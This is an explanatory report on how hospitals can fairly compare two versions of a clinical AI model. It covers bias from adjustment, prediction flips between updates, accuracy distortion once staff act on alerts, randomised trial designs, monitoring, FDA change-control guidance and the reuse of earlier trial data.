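Two versions might have the same model and threshold, but one has a confusing display and the other a clear one. If each flags the same 1,000 patients with sepsis, staff might treat 600 in time with the confusing display and 800 with the clear one.

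| | Confusing display | Clear display |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality among patients treated in time | 15% (90 of 600) | 15% (120 of 800) |
| Mortality among other patients | 20% (80 of 400) | 20% (40 of 200) |
| All deaths | 170 | 160 |

The clear display prevents 10 deaths, entirely by getting more patients treated. The adjusted comparison shows no effect because mortality within each row is identical and the adjustment removes the difference in how many patients were treated.

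Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it. This happens when the effect through the mediator is in the opposite direction to the effect through other pathways. In their simulated data, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. It also made women less likely to smoke, which lowered their risk. Adjusting for smoking removed this benefit from the estimate, so the estimated effect of education rose to 13 points.

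The main example contains a reversal of this kind if version 2's false alarms caused the poorer delivery. The poorer delivery causes more deaths than the better detection prevents. An evaluator who set delivery to 80% for both versions would report that version 2 prevents 4 deaths, but a hospital that switched to it would have 3 more deaths.

Adjustment can even make versions with identical effects appear different. Suppose the recommended treatment does nothing, and each version flags 100 severely ill patients with a 30% risk of death and 100 mildly ill patients with a 10% risk. Doctors follow version A's recommendation for 90 of the severely ill patients and 50 of the mildly ill. They trust version B less and follow its recommendation for 50 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill.

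| Deaths | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation followed | 32 of 140 (22.9%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Recommendation not followed | 8 of 60 (13.3%) | 24 of 140 (17.1%) |
| All flagged patients | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Versions A and B have the same number of deaths, but version B appears to raise mortality by almost 4 percentage points both in the group whose doctors followed the recommendation and in the group whose doctors did not. Doctors followed version B mainly for patients who were obviously ill, so 83% of the patients in its "followed" group were severely ill, compared with 64% in version A's. Severely ill patients also made up a larger share of the "not followed" group under version B, at 36% compared with 17%.

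Smit and colleagues describe the cause as collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here the collider is whether the doctor follows the recommendation, which depends on both the AI version and the severity of illness. Comparing patients with the same value of a collider creates a link between its causes, even when they are otherwise unrelated.

Adjusting for severity as well would remove the false difference in this example. In practice, some of what makes a doctor worry about a patient never enters the record.

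The main comparison should therefore adjust for confounders such as staffing and season, but not for adherence. Evaluators should still report adherence and execution for each version, because these figures help to explain the result. They can separately estimate what version 2 would achieve at 80% delivery, but this requires additional assumptions.

### How an update changes which patients are flagged

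The main example gives only the number of patients each version flags. If that number rises from 600 to 700, version 2 could flag the same 600 patients and 100 others, or it could no longer flag 100 of them and flag 200 new patients.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an update changes individual predictions. It used four datasets covering 496 Americans under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children, who wore continuous glucose monitors. The model predicted which weeks would be high-risk, meaning those with more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

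The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date and retrained the model as new batches arrived. They compared retraining on all earlier data, retraining on a random sample of it, retraining on only the latest batch, and not retraining. Average AUCs were 0.64 to 0.65 with all earlier data or the sample, and 0.59 to 0.62 with only the latest batch or no retraining. Retraining on only the latest batch also tended to widen differences in error rates between groups of patients.

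Each retraining flipped between 0% and 7% of predictions from high risk to low or the reverse. At 7%, an update would change the output for 70 of every 1,000 cases. If 35 of those cases gained an alert and 35 lost one, the total number of alerts would stay the same.

Predictions were unstable more often for some groups than for others. Among participants from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The figures were 4.2% for older participants and 1.3% for younger ones, and 5.2% for girls and 4.2% for boys. With only 496 participants, the gap between girls and boys amounts to two or three people and could easily be chance. Bilionis and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not always reveal such differences.

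Models can also disagree a great deal without any new data. Bilionis and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy at the same stage of retraining, and the pairs disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. These models were only moderately accurate, and a better sepsis model might be more stable. The study used stored data and no clinician acted on the predictions, so it doesn't show how such disagreements affect care.

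The main example shows why flips matter when evaluators interpret a fall in delivery. Suppose version 2 flags all 600 of version 1's patients plus 100 others. If staff had still treated 80% of the original 600 in time, at least 480 patients would have received timely treatment. Only 420 did, so staff must have treated fewer of those 600 in time. False alarms or a staff shortage could explain that.

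But suppose the versions flag only 500 patients in common, and version 2 flags 200 new ones. Staff could have responded to the shared patients as quickly as before, treating 400 of the 500 in time, but treated only 20 of the 200 new patients in time. Doctors may have doubted the new alerts because those patients had less obvious signs of sepsis. If so, showing doctors why the model flagged a patient might help more than recruiting more nurses.

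To distinguish these cases, evaluators need to obtain both versions' outputs for the same patients and report delivery separately for patients whom both versions flag and those whom only one flags.

### Accuracy measured after deployment

Unequal delivery also distorts the accuracy figures that hospitals collect once a version is live. Suppose a version flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would have a serious event, such as septic shock, without treatment. Treatment prevents half of these events. Another 20 events occur among the 900 patients it does not flag.

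If staff treat 90% of the flagged patients, 36 of the 40 at risk receive treatment and 18 avoid the event, so 22 events remain. If staff treat 50%, 20 of the 40 receive treatment and 10 avoid the event, so 30 events remain.

| Measured accuracy | Nobody treated | 50% treated | 90% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who have the event | 40% | 30% | 22% |
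| Sensitivity: share of events flagged | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| Specificity: share of patients without the event who are not flagged | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged patients without the event | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The model is the same in every column, but it appears less precise when staff act on it more often, because a patient counts as a false alarm if treatment prevents the event.

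Unequal delivery of care can reverse the ranking of two AI versions. Suppose 45 of every 100 patients flagged by the new version would have the event without treatment, compared with 40 for the old version, and treatment halves that risk. If staff treat 90% of the new version's flagged patients and 50% of the old version's, about 25 events per 100 flagged patients remain with the new version and 30 with the old. The new version has lower measured precision, even though it identifies at-risk patients more precisely and prevents more events.

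In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how large the distortion can become. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and altered its data to imitate clinicians acting on its alerts. In the altered data, some previously untreated flagged patients received treatment, and some of their bad outcomes were removed. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores had fewer bad outcomes than those with low scores. The fall should be smaller in real hospitals, because the 0.24 figure assumes that nearly every flagged patient receives treatment and that the treatment nearly always works.

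The three researchers and a fourth colleague first presented this simulation in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). A hospital that sees accuracy falling may retrain or abandon a model that is preventing harm.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring how often clinicians follow the recommendations, since poor measured accuracy could be a sign of success when adherence is high.

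It could also be a sign of failure. Suppose staff treat 90 of 100 flagged patients and 22 of the 100 have the event. The model may have found 40 patients at risk, with treatment preventing the event in 18, or it may have found only 22, with treatment preventing none. Adherence is 90% in both cases, so an evaluator has to know how well the treatment works to choose between them.

### Correcting accuracy for treatment

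Ansari and colleagues use the effect of treatment to recover the accuracy that the model would have had if its alerts had changed nobody's care. Their formula for positive predictive value is

corrected value = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

P(D | A) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, P(A) is the share of all patients who are flagged, and CE(M) is the change the model causes in the risk of the event across all patients. CE(M) is negative when the alerts prevent events.

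To estimate CE(M), an evaluator multiplies the average effect of treatment among treated patients by the share of patients who received it after deployment, then subtracts the same product for the period before deployment. In the example, nobody received the treatment before the alert, and treatment lowers the average flagged patient's risk from 40% to 20%. If staff treat 90 of the 1,000 patients, CE(M) is −0.20 × 0.09 = −0.018, and the corrected value is 0.22 + 0.018/0.10 = 0.40. If they treat 50, the corrected value is 0.30 + 0.010/0.10, which is also 0.40.

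The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the true effect of treatment. A hospital has to estimate that effect, usually from records in which doctors treated the sickest patients. If an evaluator estimated the effect at 15 points instead of 20, the corrected values would be 35.5% with 90% treated and 37.5% with 50% treated. The error is larger when staff act more often, so the version they follow more often would still look less precise.

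The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the model affects care only through its alerts. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the method does not apply directly to it.

Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another predictor can make matters worse. Doctors tend to treat patients who are already at high risk, so the model may learn to associate treatment with bad outcomes and then assign an even higher risk to the patients whom treatment has protected. Withholding the output for randomly chosen patients would give an accurate measurement, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alert.

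### When live use makes a version look better

Live use can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model, the second sent alerts and the first ran silently. They counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a body-fluid culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose organ failure has another cause can be recorded as having sepsis. Only the second version could produce such cases, so the comparison may have favoured it.

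Wong and colleagues offer two reasons to think the effect was small. The hospitals had used the first version's alerts before and changed nothing else in the workflow, and the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. The stable rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total can stay the same while recorded cases shift from patients the first version would have flagged to patients the second flagged. Still, the second version was more accurate at every site and threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, and this bias seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

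A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies, which makes the prediction look correct.

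A change in measured accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish whether the version has become more or less useful. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring accuracy from monitoring clinical outcomes, and separates both from research that estimates the AI's causal effects. It proposes rules for when a warning from either kind of monitoring should lead to a formal study.

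### Training the next version on treated patients

The same distortion can pass into the next version through its training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a model retrained after successful treatment can underestimate the risk to future patients who might not receive that treatment. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* finds that replacing a score that already guides care with an updated one leaves the predicted risks miscalibrated.

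In the example with 90% treated, 22 of 100 flagged patients had the event. A new version trained on these patients' records could estimate the risk for similar patients at 22%. If its alert threshold is 30%, it will not flag them. Without an alert, they would go untreated, and 40 of 100 would have the event.

Running the new version silently would not reveal the problem. While the old version's alerts still prompt treatment, the new version predicts 22 events among these patients and 22 occur, so its predictions look accurate. The other 18 events occur only after the hospital switches off the old alerts.

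## Designing a fair comparison of two versions

A hospital deciding whether to replace version 1 of a sepsis alert with version 2 might ask whether version 2's outputs are better, assuming staff respond to both versions in the same way. Or it might ask whether patients would do better after the switch, including the effects of any change in how much staff trust the alerts and how much work the alerts create. These questions can have different answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with sepsis, version 2 prevented 4 deaths if staff delivered care as they did under version 1, but led to 3 more deaths if its false alarms led staff to deliver that care less often.

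A hospital deciding whether to switch versions needs to know the total effect of the switch, including any change in staff trust and workload. A developer choosing a model for an existing display may care more about the effect of the outputs alone, because the developer can still change the threshold or the display if staff respond badly. Evaluators have to decide which effect to measure before they choose a design, because a design that holds trust equal can't detect a loss of trust.

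*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) builds this distinction into a causal model in which a patient's outcome depends on the patient, the AI's output for that patient, and the AI's overall performance, which affects how much users trust it. The effect of the outputs alone is the change in patient outcomes when the outputs change and trust stays the same.

The more accurate of two versions may not save more patients. Chen and Oberst simulated four equally large groups of patients. An alert raised survival by only about 10 percentage points in the highest-risk group, where clinicians may already be paying attention, and by about 50 points in the others. By their figures, a model that alerted for the two highest-risk groups was correct for 62.5% of patients, and 48% of all patients survived. A model that alerted for everyone except the highest-risk group was correct for only 47.5%, but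 71% of all patients survived.

### Five ways to assign the versions

| Design | Calendar time | Carry-over | Staff learning | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after: every ward switches on one day | Cannot be separated from the version | Habits from version 1 persist under version 2 | Only version 2 has a learning period | Total effect, if little else changed |
| Stepped introduction: wards switch one after another, in random order | Version 2's patients come later on average | As above, on each ward | The first wards have months of practice, the last only weeks | Total effect |
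| Cluster randomisation: each ward keeps one version | Equal | Little, unless staff move between wards | Unequal at first if staff already know version 1 | Total effect |
| Cluster crossover: each ward uses both, in random order | Balanced if half the wards start with each version | Trust or distrust lasts into the second period | Staff have to adjust in each period | Total effect, if the periods are long |
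| Patient-level randomisation: both versions run behind one display | Equal | Lessons from one version's alerts affect care under the other | Shared | Effect of the outputs |

A before-and-after comparison can be enough to detect a large, immediate effect. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based alert at NYU Langone Health in New York that reminded nurses to order flu vaccines and appeared about 23 times per patient per day. When the team removed the button that let nurses dismiss it, the figure fell to 8.4, and a change of season is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But the share of patients who met the vaccination standard by discharge was 90.8% in one round of testing, between February and April, and 87.7% after the change, between September and December. Because these periods fell in different seasons, the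 3-point difference doesn't show whether the new alert reduced vaccinations.

With a stepped introduction, evaluators can compare, in the same week, wards that have switched with wards that haven't, but they still have to adjust for time. Suppose timely treatment improves by 2 percentage points a month on every ward and the two versions are equally good. Four wards switch one at a time, at the start of months 2, 3, 4 and 5 of a five-month study. The average month of use is then month 2 for version 1 and month 4 for version 2, so without that adjustment version 2 would appear 4 percentage points better.

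Cluster randomisation runs both versions over the same months, and each group of clinicians learns how far to trust the version it uses. Nurses on a version 2 ward see only version 2's alerts, including its false alarms, as they would after a switch. The drawback is that wards differ and there are usually few of them. Austrian and colleagues randomised outpatient practices, in three groups, to different wordings of an alert about helping patients to stop smoking. Clinicians acted on 26.8% of alerts with a message about revenue and 20.8% of those with a message about quality of care. Before the experiment, when all practices had the same alert, the figures for those two groups were 26.5% and 20.5%. Only these baseline data showed that nearly all of the gap existed before the wording changed.

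Patients on the same ward also tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. The number of patients needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.02, the trial needs about five times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

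A crossover needs fewer wards because it compares each ward with itself. But if version 2's false alarms lead nurses to leave alerts for later, nurses on a ward that used version 2 first may keep that habit for weeks after changing to version 1. This would make version 1 look worse than it is. Evaluators can exclude the first weeks of each period from the analysis, but it is hard to know in advance how long the habit will last.

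Randomising individual patients avoids differences between wards and seasons. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a Swedish trial in which a sepsis algorithm scored all 305 patients but showed alerts only for those randomly assigned to them. To compare two versions, both could score every patient, with staff seeing only the alerts from the version assigned to that patient. If the alerts look identical, staff can't tell which version sent one, so they trust both about equally.

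When the same nurses see alerts from both versions, their trust in the alerts will differ from what it would be with either version alone. Suppose 30% of version 1's alerts and 20% of version 2's are correct, and version 2 sends twice as many. With half the patients on each version, about 23% of the alerts that nurses see are correct, so they will trust version 2's alerts more than if they saw only those.

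Randomising patients works poorly for testing changes to the display, because the same nurse can see both versions. In a randomised round of the flu trial by Austrian and colleagues, the new alert included a message that nurses could order the vaccine without a doctor's signature. It appeared 23.1 times per patient per day, compared with 23.6 for the old alert. A nurse who read the new message once would also have known the rule when treating patients assigned to the old alert, so the similar rates could mean either that the message had no effect or that it worked in both groups.

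Evaluators can learn more from a cluster trial if both versions score every patient and the hospital stores the outputs. Suppose patients flagged by both versions receive timely treatment 80% of the time on version 1 wards and 70% on version 2 wards. If the first alerts also come at the same time, the gap must come from trust, workload or differences between the wards. Chen and Oberst propose this kind of check to test their assumption that, for a given output, a better-performing model never leads to worse outcomes. They suggest a similar check on patients for whom neither model alerts. If these patients fare worse under one version, its alerts for other patients may be drawing nurses away from them.

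### Randomising only the patients on whom the versions differ

Most patients would get the same output from either version, so randomising them doesn't help compare the outputs. A more efficient design runs both versions on every patient and randomises only those whose outputs differ. Staff see an alert if both versions flag a patient and no alert if neither does. If only one does, the computer randomly chooses which version to follow.

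Suppose the versions differ on 10% of patients, and following version 2 instead of version 1 lowers mortality among those patients by 2 percentage points. The choice of version doesn't affect the other 90%, so the difference in mortality across the whole population is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points.

The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. The effect is ten times as large among discordant patients. With similar variance, the trial therefore has to randomise only about a hundredth as many patients. It has to screen ten patients to find each one, so it screens about a tenth as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect when about 15% of patients die, the numbers are:

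| | Randomise everyone | Randomise discordant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality under versions 1 and 2 | 15.0% and 14.8% | 15% and 13% |
| Patients randomised | About 1,000,000 | About 9,400 |
| Patients screened | About 1,000,000 | About 94,000 |

The saving is smaller if discordant patients are at higher risk than the rest, as they may well be. If 15% of discordant patients die, compared with 3% of the whole population, a trial that randomised everyone would need about 220,000 patients. The discordant design would still need to screen 94,000 patients, just over two-fifths as many, and randomise 9,400 of them, about 1/23 as many as the other trial.

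If a trial randomised everyone and stored both versions' outputs, evaluators can achieve the same gain by restricting the analysis to discordant patients. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) splits patients in a similar way to reuse an earlier trial's data.

Evaluators should report the two kinds of disagreement separately. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 80 are flagged only by version 2 and 20 only by version 1. An alert lowers the risk of death by 3 percentage points in the first group and 2 percentage points in the second. Switching from version 1 to version 2 prevents 2.4 deaths among the 80 and causes 0.4 among the 20, for a net benefit of 2 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. A third version that flagged both groups would prevent 0.4 more deaths than version 2 but would also send more alerts.

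With hourly rescoring, the versions can also disagree about timing. If version 2 flags a patient at 09:00 and version 1 would do so at 10:00, they disagree for an hour. The simplest rule is to randomise at the first disagreement, follow the assigned version for the rest of the stay and measure time from randomisation. The trial will then include patients whom both versions would eventually flag, as well as the 10% whom only one version would ever flag. An ethics committee may also want a safety rule, such as showing a hidden alert if the score rises far above the threshold.

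The design does not measure how a switch would affect patients on whom the versions agree. Suppose both versions flag another 80 of the 1,000 patients. Version 1 then sends 100 alerts and version 2 sends 160. During the trial, staff see the 80 shared alerts and half of the 100 others, for a total of 130. After a switch to version 2, they would see 160. If the heavier load slowed their response and raised mortality by 2.5 percentage points among the 80 patients both versions flag, it would cause 2 more deaths and cancel the whole benefit.

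A hospital could therefore use discordant-case randomisation to test whether version 2's outputs are better, then introduce version 2 ward by ward in random order to see whether staff still deliver the recommended care.

### Short randomised deployments

Randomised comparisons can be short. Austrian and colleagues propose running them inside the record system, modelled on the A/B tests that software companies use to choose between designs. They ran each version for about four to six weeks and used the results to plan the next round. In the first flu trial, the existing alert was the control. The hospital's ethics board agreed that such projects would usually count as quality improvement and not need its review. A board might reasonably be stricter about an AI that influences who gets antibiotics.

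A few weeks are enough to compare how often patients receive timely treatment under each version, but not to compare deaths. If 60% of flagged patients receive timely treatment under one version and 70% under the other, about 350 patients in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that randomises 30 flagged patients a day would finish in under four weeks.

A third group whose alerts stay hidden would add about 12 days. It is useful because two versions that perform equally well may both have no effect. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested an alert about gaps in patients' problem lists, the records of their current diagnoses. For clinicians in the control group, the software generated and logged each alert but did not display it. The researchers could then compare patients whose alerts were displayed with patients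 whose alerts were hidden.

Silent running should come before the live trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* lists choosing thresholds and testing how the AI fits into the workflow among the uses of silent running. A threshold that produces too many alerts for the ward to handle would waste much of a five-week trial.

Staff are still getting used to version 2 during a short trial, so evaluators can leave out the first week or two and measure delivery again after several months.

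### A quasi-experiment for models that keep changing

Some hospitals update their models so often that no version lasts long enough for a trial. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) adapt the regression discontinuity design to this situation in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*. The Stanford deterioration study used the ordinary form of this design, comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold.

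Updates complicate this comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change the model or threshold, which in turn changes who is treated later. The proposed solution is to work out the score that each patient would have received at every other point in the sequence, under the model and threshold then in force. The researchers then proceed in three steps:

1. They model outcomes as a function of all these scores, separately for patients assigned to the intervention and patients not assigned to it.
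2. They use the model to predict each patient's outcome with and without the intervention.
3. They average the difference, giving most weight to patients whose score under the latest version is close to the risk of interest, usually the current threshold.

Updates can help the comparison because the data then include similar patients with and without the intervention. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets the intervention while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

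The method's two main assumptions are that expected outcomes change smoothly with the scores, apart from any jump the intervention causes at the threshold, and that the researchers can reconstruct the scores. The hospital therefore has to keep every old model, threshold and set of inputs. Staff must also not manipulate the inputs. For example, a nurse who repeats a pulse reading until the score crosses the threshold would bias the result.

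The mathematics also depends on patients who arrive at different times being alike, which would not hold in a winter with sicker patients. It further depends on one patient's treatment not affecting another's outcome, which would not hold on a ward where the same nurses must respond to several alerts at once.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease. In one, the threshold started at 10% and changed every 100 patients after the first 400, to keep referrals at about 30%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), close to the true value of 24.7. The estimate was less precise when the model itself changed. With regular recalibration, the estimated effect on cardiovascular events was 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5), compared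 with a true value of 9.0. The researchers advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to keep updates small and infrequent, to avoid fitting the model to random noise.

The method estimates how much being assigned to the intervention helps patients near the threshold, whether or not they receive it. A hospital can use this estimate to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The method does not estimate the difference between version 1 and version 2, and it would miss most of the benefit of an update that improved the scores of patients far from the threshold.

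### Head-to-head trials so far

No published trial appears to have randomised patients or wards between two versions of the same clinical AI and measured the treatment that followed. Wong and colleagues compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model in live use, but the first version ran silently, so they could compare accuracy but not the care patients received.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied two systems with different false-positive rates and included a control group.

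| | Control | System A: 3.2% false positives | System B: 0.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Resections that were not of true lesions | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

These results fit the idea that false alarms use up doctors' attention and lead to unnecessary procedures. But A and B are different systems and may also differ in how well they detect real adenomas, so the study can't isolate the effect of the false-positive rate.

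Many more trials have compared a colonoscopy AI with standard colonoscopy than with another AI. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. Compared with standard colonoscopy, ENDO-AID raised the adenoma detection rate by 26% and GI Genius raised it by 15%. Dividing one risk ratio by the other suggests that ENDO-AID finds adenomas in about 10% more patients than GI Genius, but a rough 95% interval runs from 3% fewer to 23% more. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* likewise concludes that the systems cannot be firmly ranked, because there are few direct comparisons and software versions may differ.

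*Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GI Genius on 101 recorded colonoscopies. Recordings allow a fair comparison of outputs because every version is tested on the same polyps, but no doctor acts on the results.

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial of two versions of a non-AI alert recommending beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. Clinicians prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 alerts from the improved version and after none of 59 from the commercial one. However, the improved version produced alerts for 61 patients and the commercial one for 26. Patients with an alert may therefore differ between the groups, so a safer analysis would count prescriptions among all eligible patients.

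### Monitoring delivery by version and week

Whatever the design, evaluators need to monitor delivery during the comparison and after the hospital switches versions. Austrian and colleagues chose safety measures before each launch and built reports that showed almost immediately how staff were responding to each version. The table gives a possible plan for the sepsis alert, with invented limits.

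| Measure, for each version and week | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who receive antibiotics within two hours | Below 65% | Check the event log within a day; return to version 1 if the fall is real |
| Mean time to treatment, capped at 180 minutes | 20 minutes above version 1's usual mean, two weeks running | Find the segment that has become slower |
| Alerts per 100 patients | 25% above the number expected from silent running | Review the threshold |
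| Antibiotic courses per 1,000 patients seen | 10% above the usual rate, four weeks running | Independent review of a sample |

A warning limit has to allow for chance. Suppose 60 patients a week trigger an alert and staff normally treat 80% of them in time. If the limit were 75%, the weekly rate would fall below it about one week in eight even if nothing had changed, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. A limit of 65% would rarely produce a false warning, and if the true rate fell to 60%, the weekly rate would still be below the limit about three weeks in four.

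Version 1 should keep running silently for a while after the switch. This lets the hospital still report delivery separately for patients whom both versions flag, and count time to treatment from the first alert by either version.

The hospital should not change the care pathway on the same day as the AI version, because evaluators could not separate the two effects in a before-and-after chart. In a randomised comparison, a pathway change that reaches both groups on the same day distorts the comparison less, but the evaluators should still report results separately for the periods before and after it.

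Fosset and colleagues count alert burden and staff adherence to the intended workflow as part of routine monitoring. If this monitoring shows a warning sign, a hospital can return to version 1 without waiting for proof that version 2 is the cause.

### What the FDA asks about planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified updates later without a new submission for each. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the updates, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact.

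The FDA's December 2024 issue of the guidance explains these parts in detail. Manufacturers should test each updated version against both the original and the most recent version, using acceptance criteria set in advance. If an update fails and they cannot resolve the failure, they should not release it. Comparing with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each of five updates lowered sensitivity by 1 percentage point, each might pass a comparison with the version before it, but the last would be 5 points worse than the original.

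The impact assessment should compare the device with and without each update and weigh the benefits and risks, including harm and unintended bias. It should also explain how the testing keeps the device safe and effective, and consider how the updates affect one another and their combined effect.

This examination of the device is fairly demanding, but it covers little of the care that follows. The questions on performance and monitoring do not mention whether patients received the recommended treatment or how long they waited. The closest question is whether testing on stored data is sufficient, or whether users need to interact with the device to assess its performance or a clinical risk. A manufacturer that judges stored data sufficient might never observe how clinicians respond to the new version.

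Several of the monitoring questions would still help a hospital: how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates, how users will see which version produced an output, and whether there is a plan to return to an earlier version. The guidance also allows for automatic updates and for updates that differ between sites. A hospital running a trial therefore needs the manufacturer to agree to keep both versions unchanged until the trial ends, or at least to report the exact time of every change.

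## Reusing an earlier trial to evaluate a new version

Developers update clinical AI more often than hospitals can run randomised trials, so a hospital that has already tested version 1 may want to use the same data to judge version 2. Evaluators can run version 2 on the trial patients' stored records and see whom it would have flagged. But those records reflect the care that staff delivered during the trial, and today's staff may deliver that care more or less often.

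Two methods from 2025 deal with this. BRIDGE combines the old data with data from new patients to estimate the effect of using version 2. Chen and Oberst's method needs no new patients, but it gives a range instead of a single estimate.

### How BRIDGE combines old and new patients

Michael Nercessian and colleagues proposed BRIDGE in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*. They focus on trials that enrol only patients the AI flags as high-risk and randomly assign them to an intervention or standard care. Such a trial measures how much the intervention helps the patients flagged by that version of the AI.

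Their main example is breast cancer screening, in which a model estimates a woman's risk from her mammogram and high-risk women may have an additional MRI scan. Evaluators with a finished trial of version 1 would proceed as follows:

1. Run version 2 on the mammograms of the women in the old trial.
2. Keep the records of women whom both versions flag, from both the MRI group and the control group. Leave out women whom only version 1 flags, since version 2 would not select them.
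3. Recruit women whom only version 2 flags, and randomly assign them to MRI or standard screening. The old trial enrolled no such women.
4. Recruit more women whom both versions flag only if the old trial has too few.
5. Estimate the effect of MRI separately in the two groups and combine the results.

The combined effect is a weighted average:

Δ = c × (effect in patients whom both versions flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients whom only version 2 flags)

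Here c is the share of version 2's flagged patients whom version 1 also flags. Suppose c is 50%, and MRI prevents 8 advanced cancers per 1,000 women whom both versions flag and 4 per 1,000 women whom only version 2 flags. Then Δ is 6 per 1,000. An evaluator who applied the old result for the shared women to everyone version 2 flags would expect 8 per 1,000.

### The simulated breast MRI trial

Nercessian and colleagues tested the idea with two real models and a simulated trial. The older model, ImgOnly DL, reads each mammogram view separately, and its successor, Mirai, reads all four standard views together. They ran both on 130,712 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, and flagged each model's highest-scoring 5% as high-risk. ImgOnly DL flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that Mirai flagged.

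They then assumed that 2% of high-risk women would develop the cancers the trial counts, and that MRI would lower this risk by 30%, or 0.6 percentage points. They planned for four control patients per MRI patient and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Patients | MRI | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a trial of Mirai | 4,079 | 16,313 | 20,392 |
| Reused from a completed trial of ImgOnly DL | 1,901 | 7,602 | 9,503 |
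| Still to recruit | 2,178 | 8,711 | 10,889 |

At $1,500 per scan, avoiding 1,901 scans saves $2,851,500. If the old trial were half complete, evaluators could reuse 4,751 records and save about half as much.

The design requires fewer enrolments and scans, but it may not save time. A screening programme would need to screen about 408,000 women to find 20,392 in Mirai's top 5%. It would need to screen about the same number to find 10,889 whom only Mirai flags, because they make up about 2.7% of those screened. Each new participant then needs three years of follow-up.

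The saving also shrinks if version 2 flags fewer patients than version 1. Suppose version 1 flags 100 women and version 2 flags 50, including 40 whom version 1 also flags. These 40 make up 80% of the women version 2 flags, but only 40% of those version 1 flags, who are the women enrolled in the old trial. If each trial needs 10,000 women, the new trial could use 8,000 shared women, but the old data would contain only 4,000. The new trial would have to recruit 6,000 women instead of 2,000.

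Overlap between models varied widely. It was 64.8% for two sepsis models that differed only in whether they used fixed patient details such as age, but 2.5% for Mirai and an earlier model trained to predict breast density rather than cancer. The sepsis figure appears to be based on hourly measurements rather than patients, because its confidence interval of 64.4% to 65.1% is far too narrow for the roughly 1,200 patients who would make up the top 5%. A trial enrols patients, so evaluators would have to recalculate the overlap per patient before planning one.

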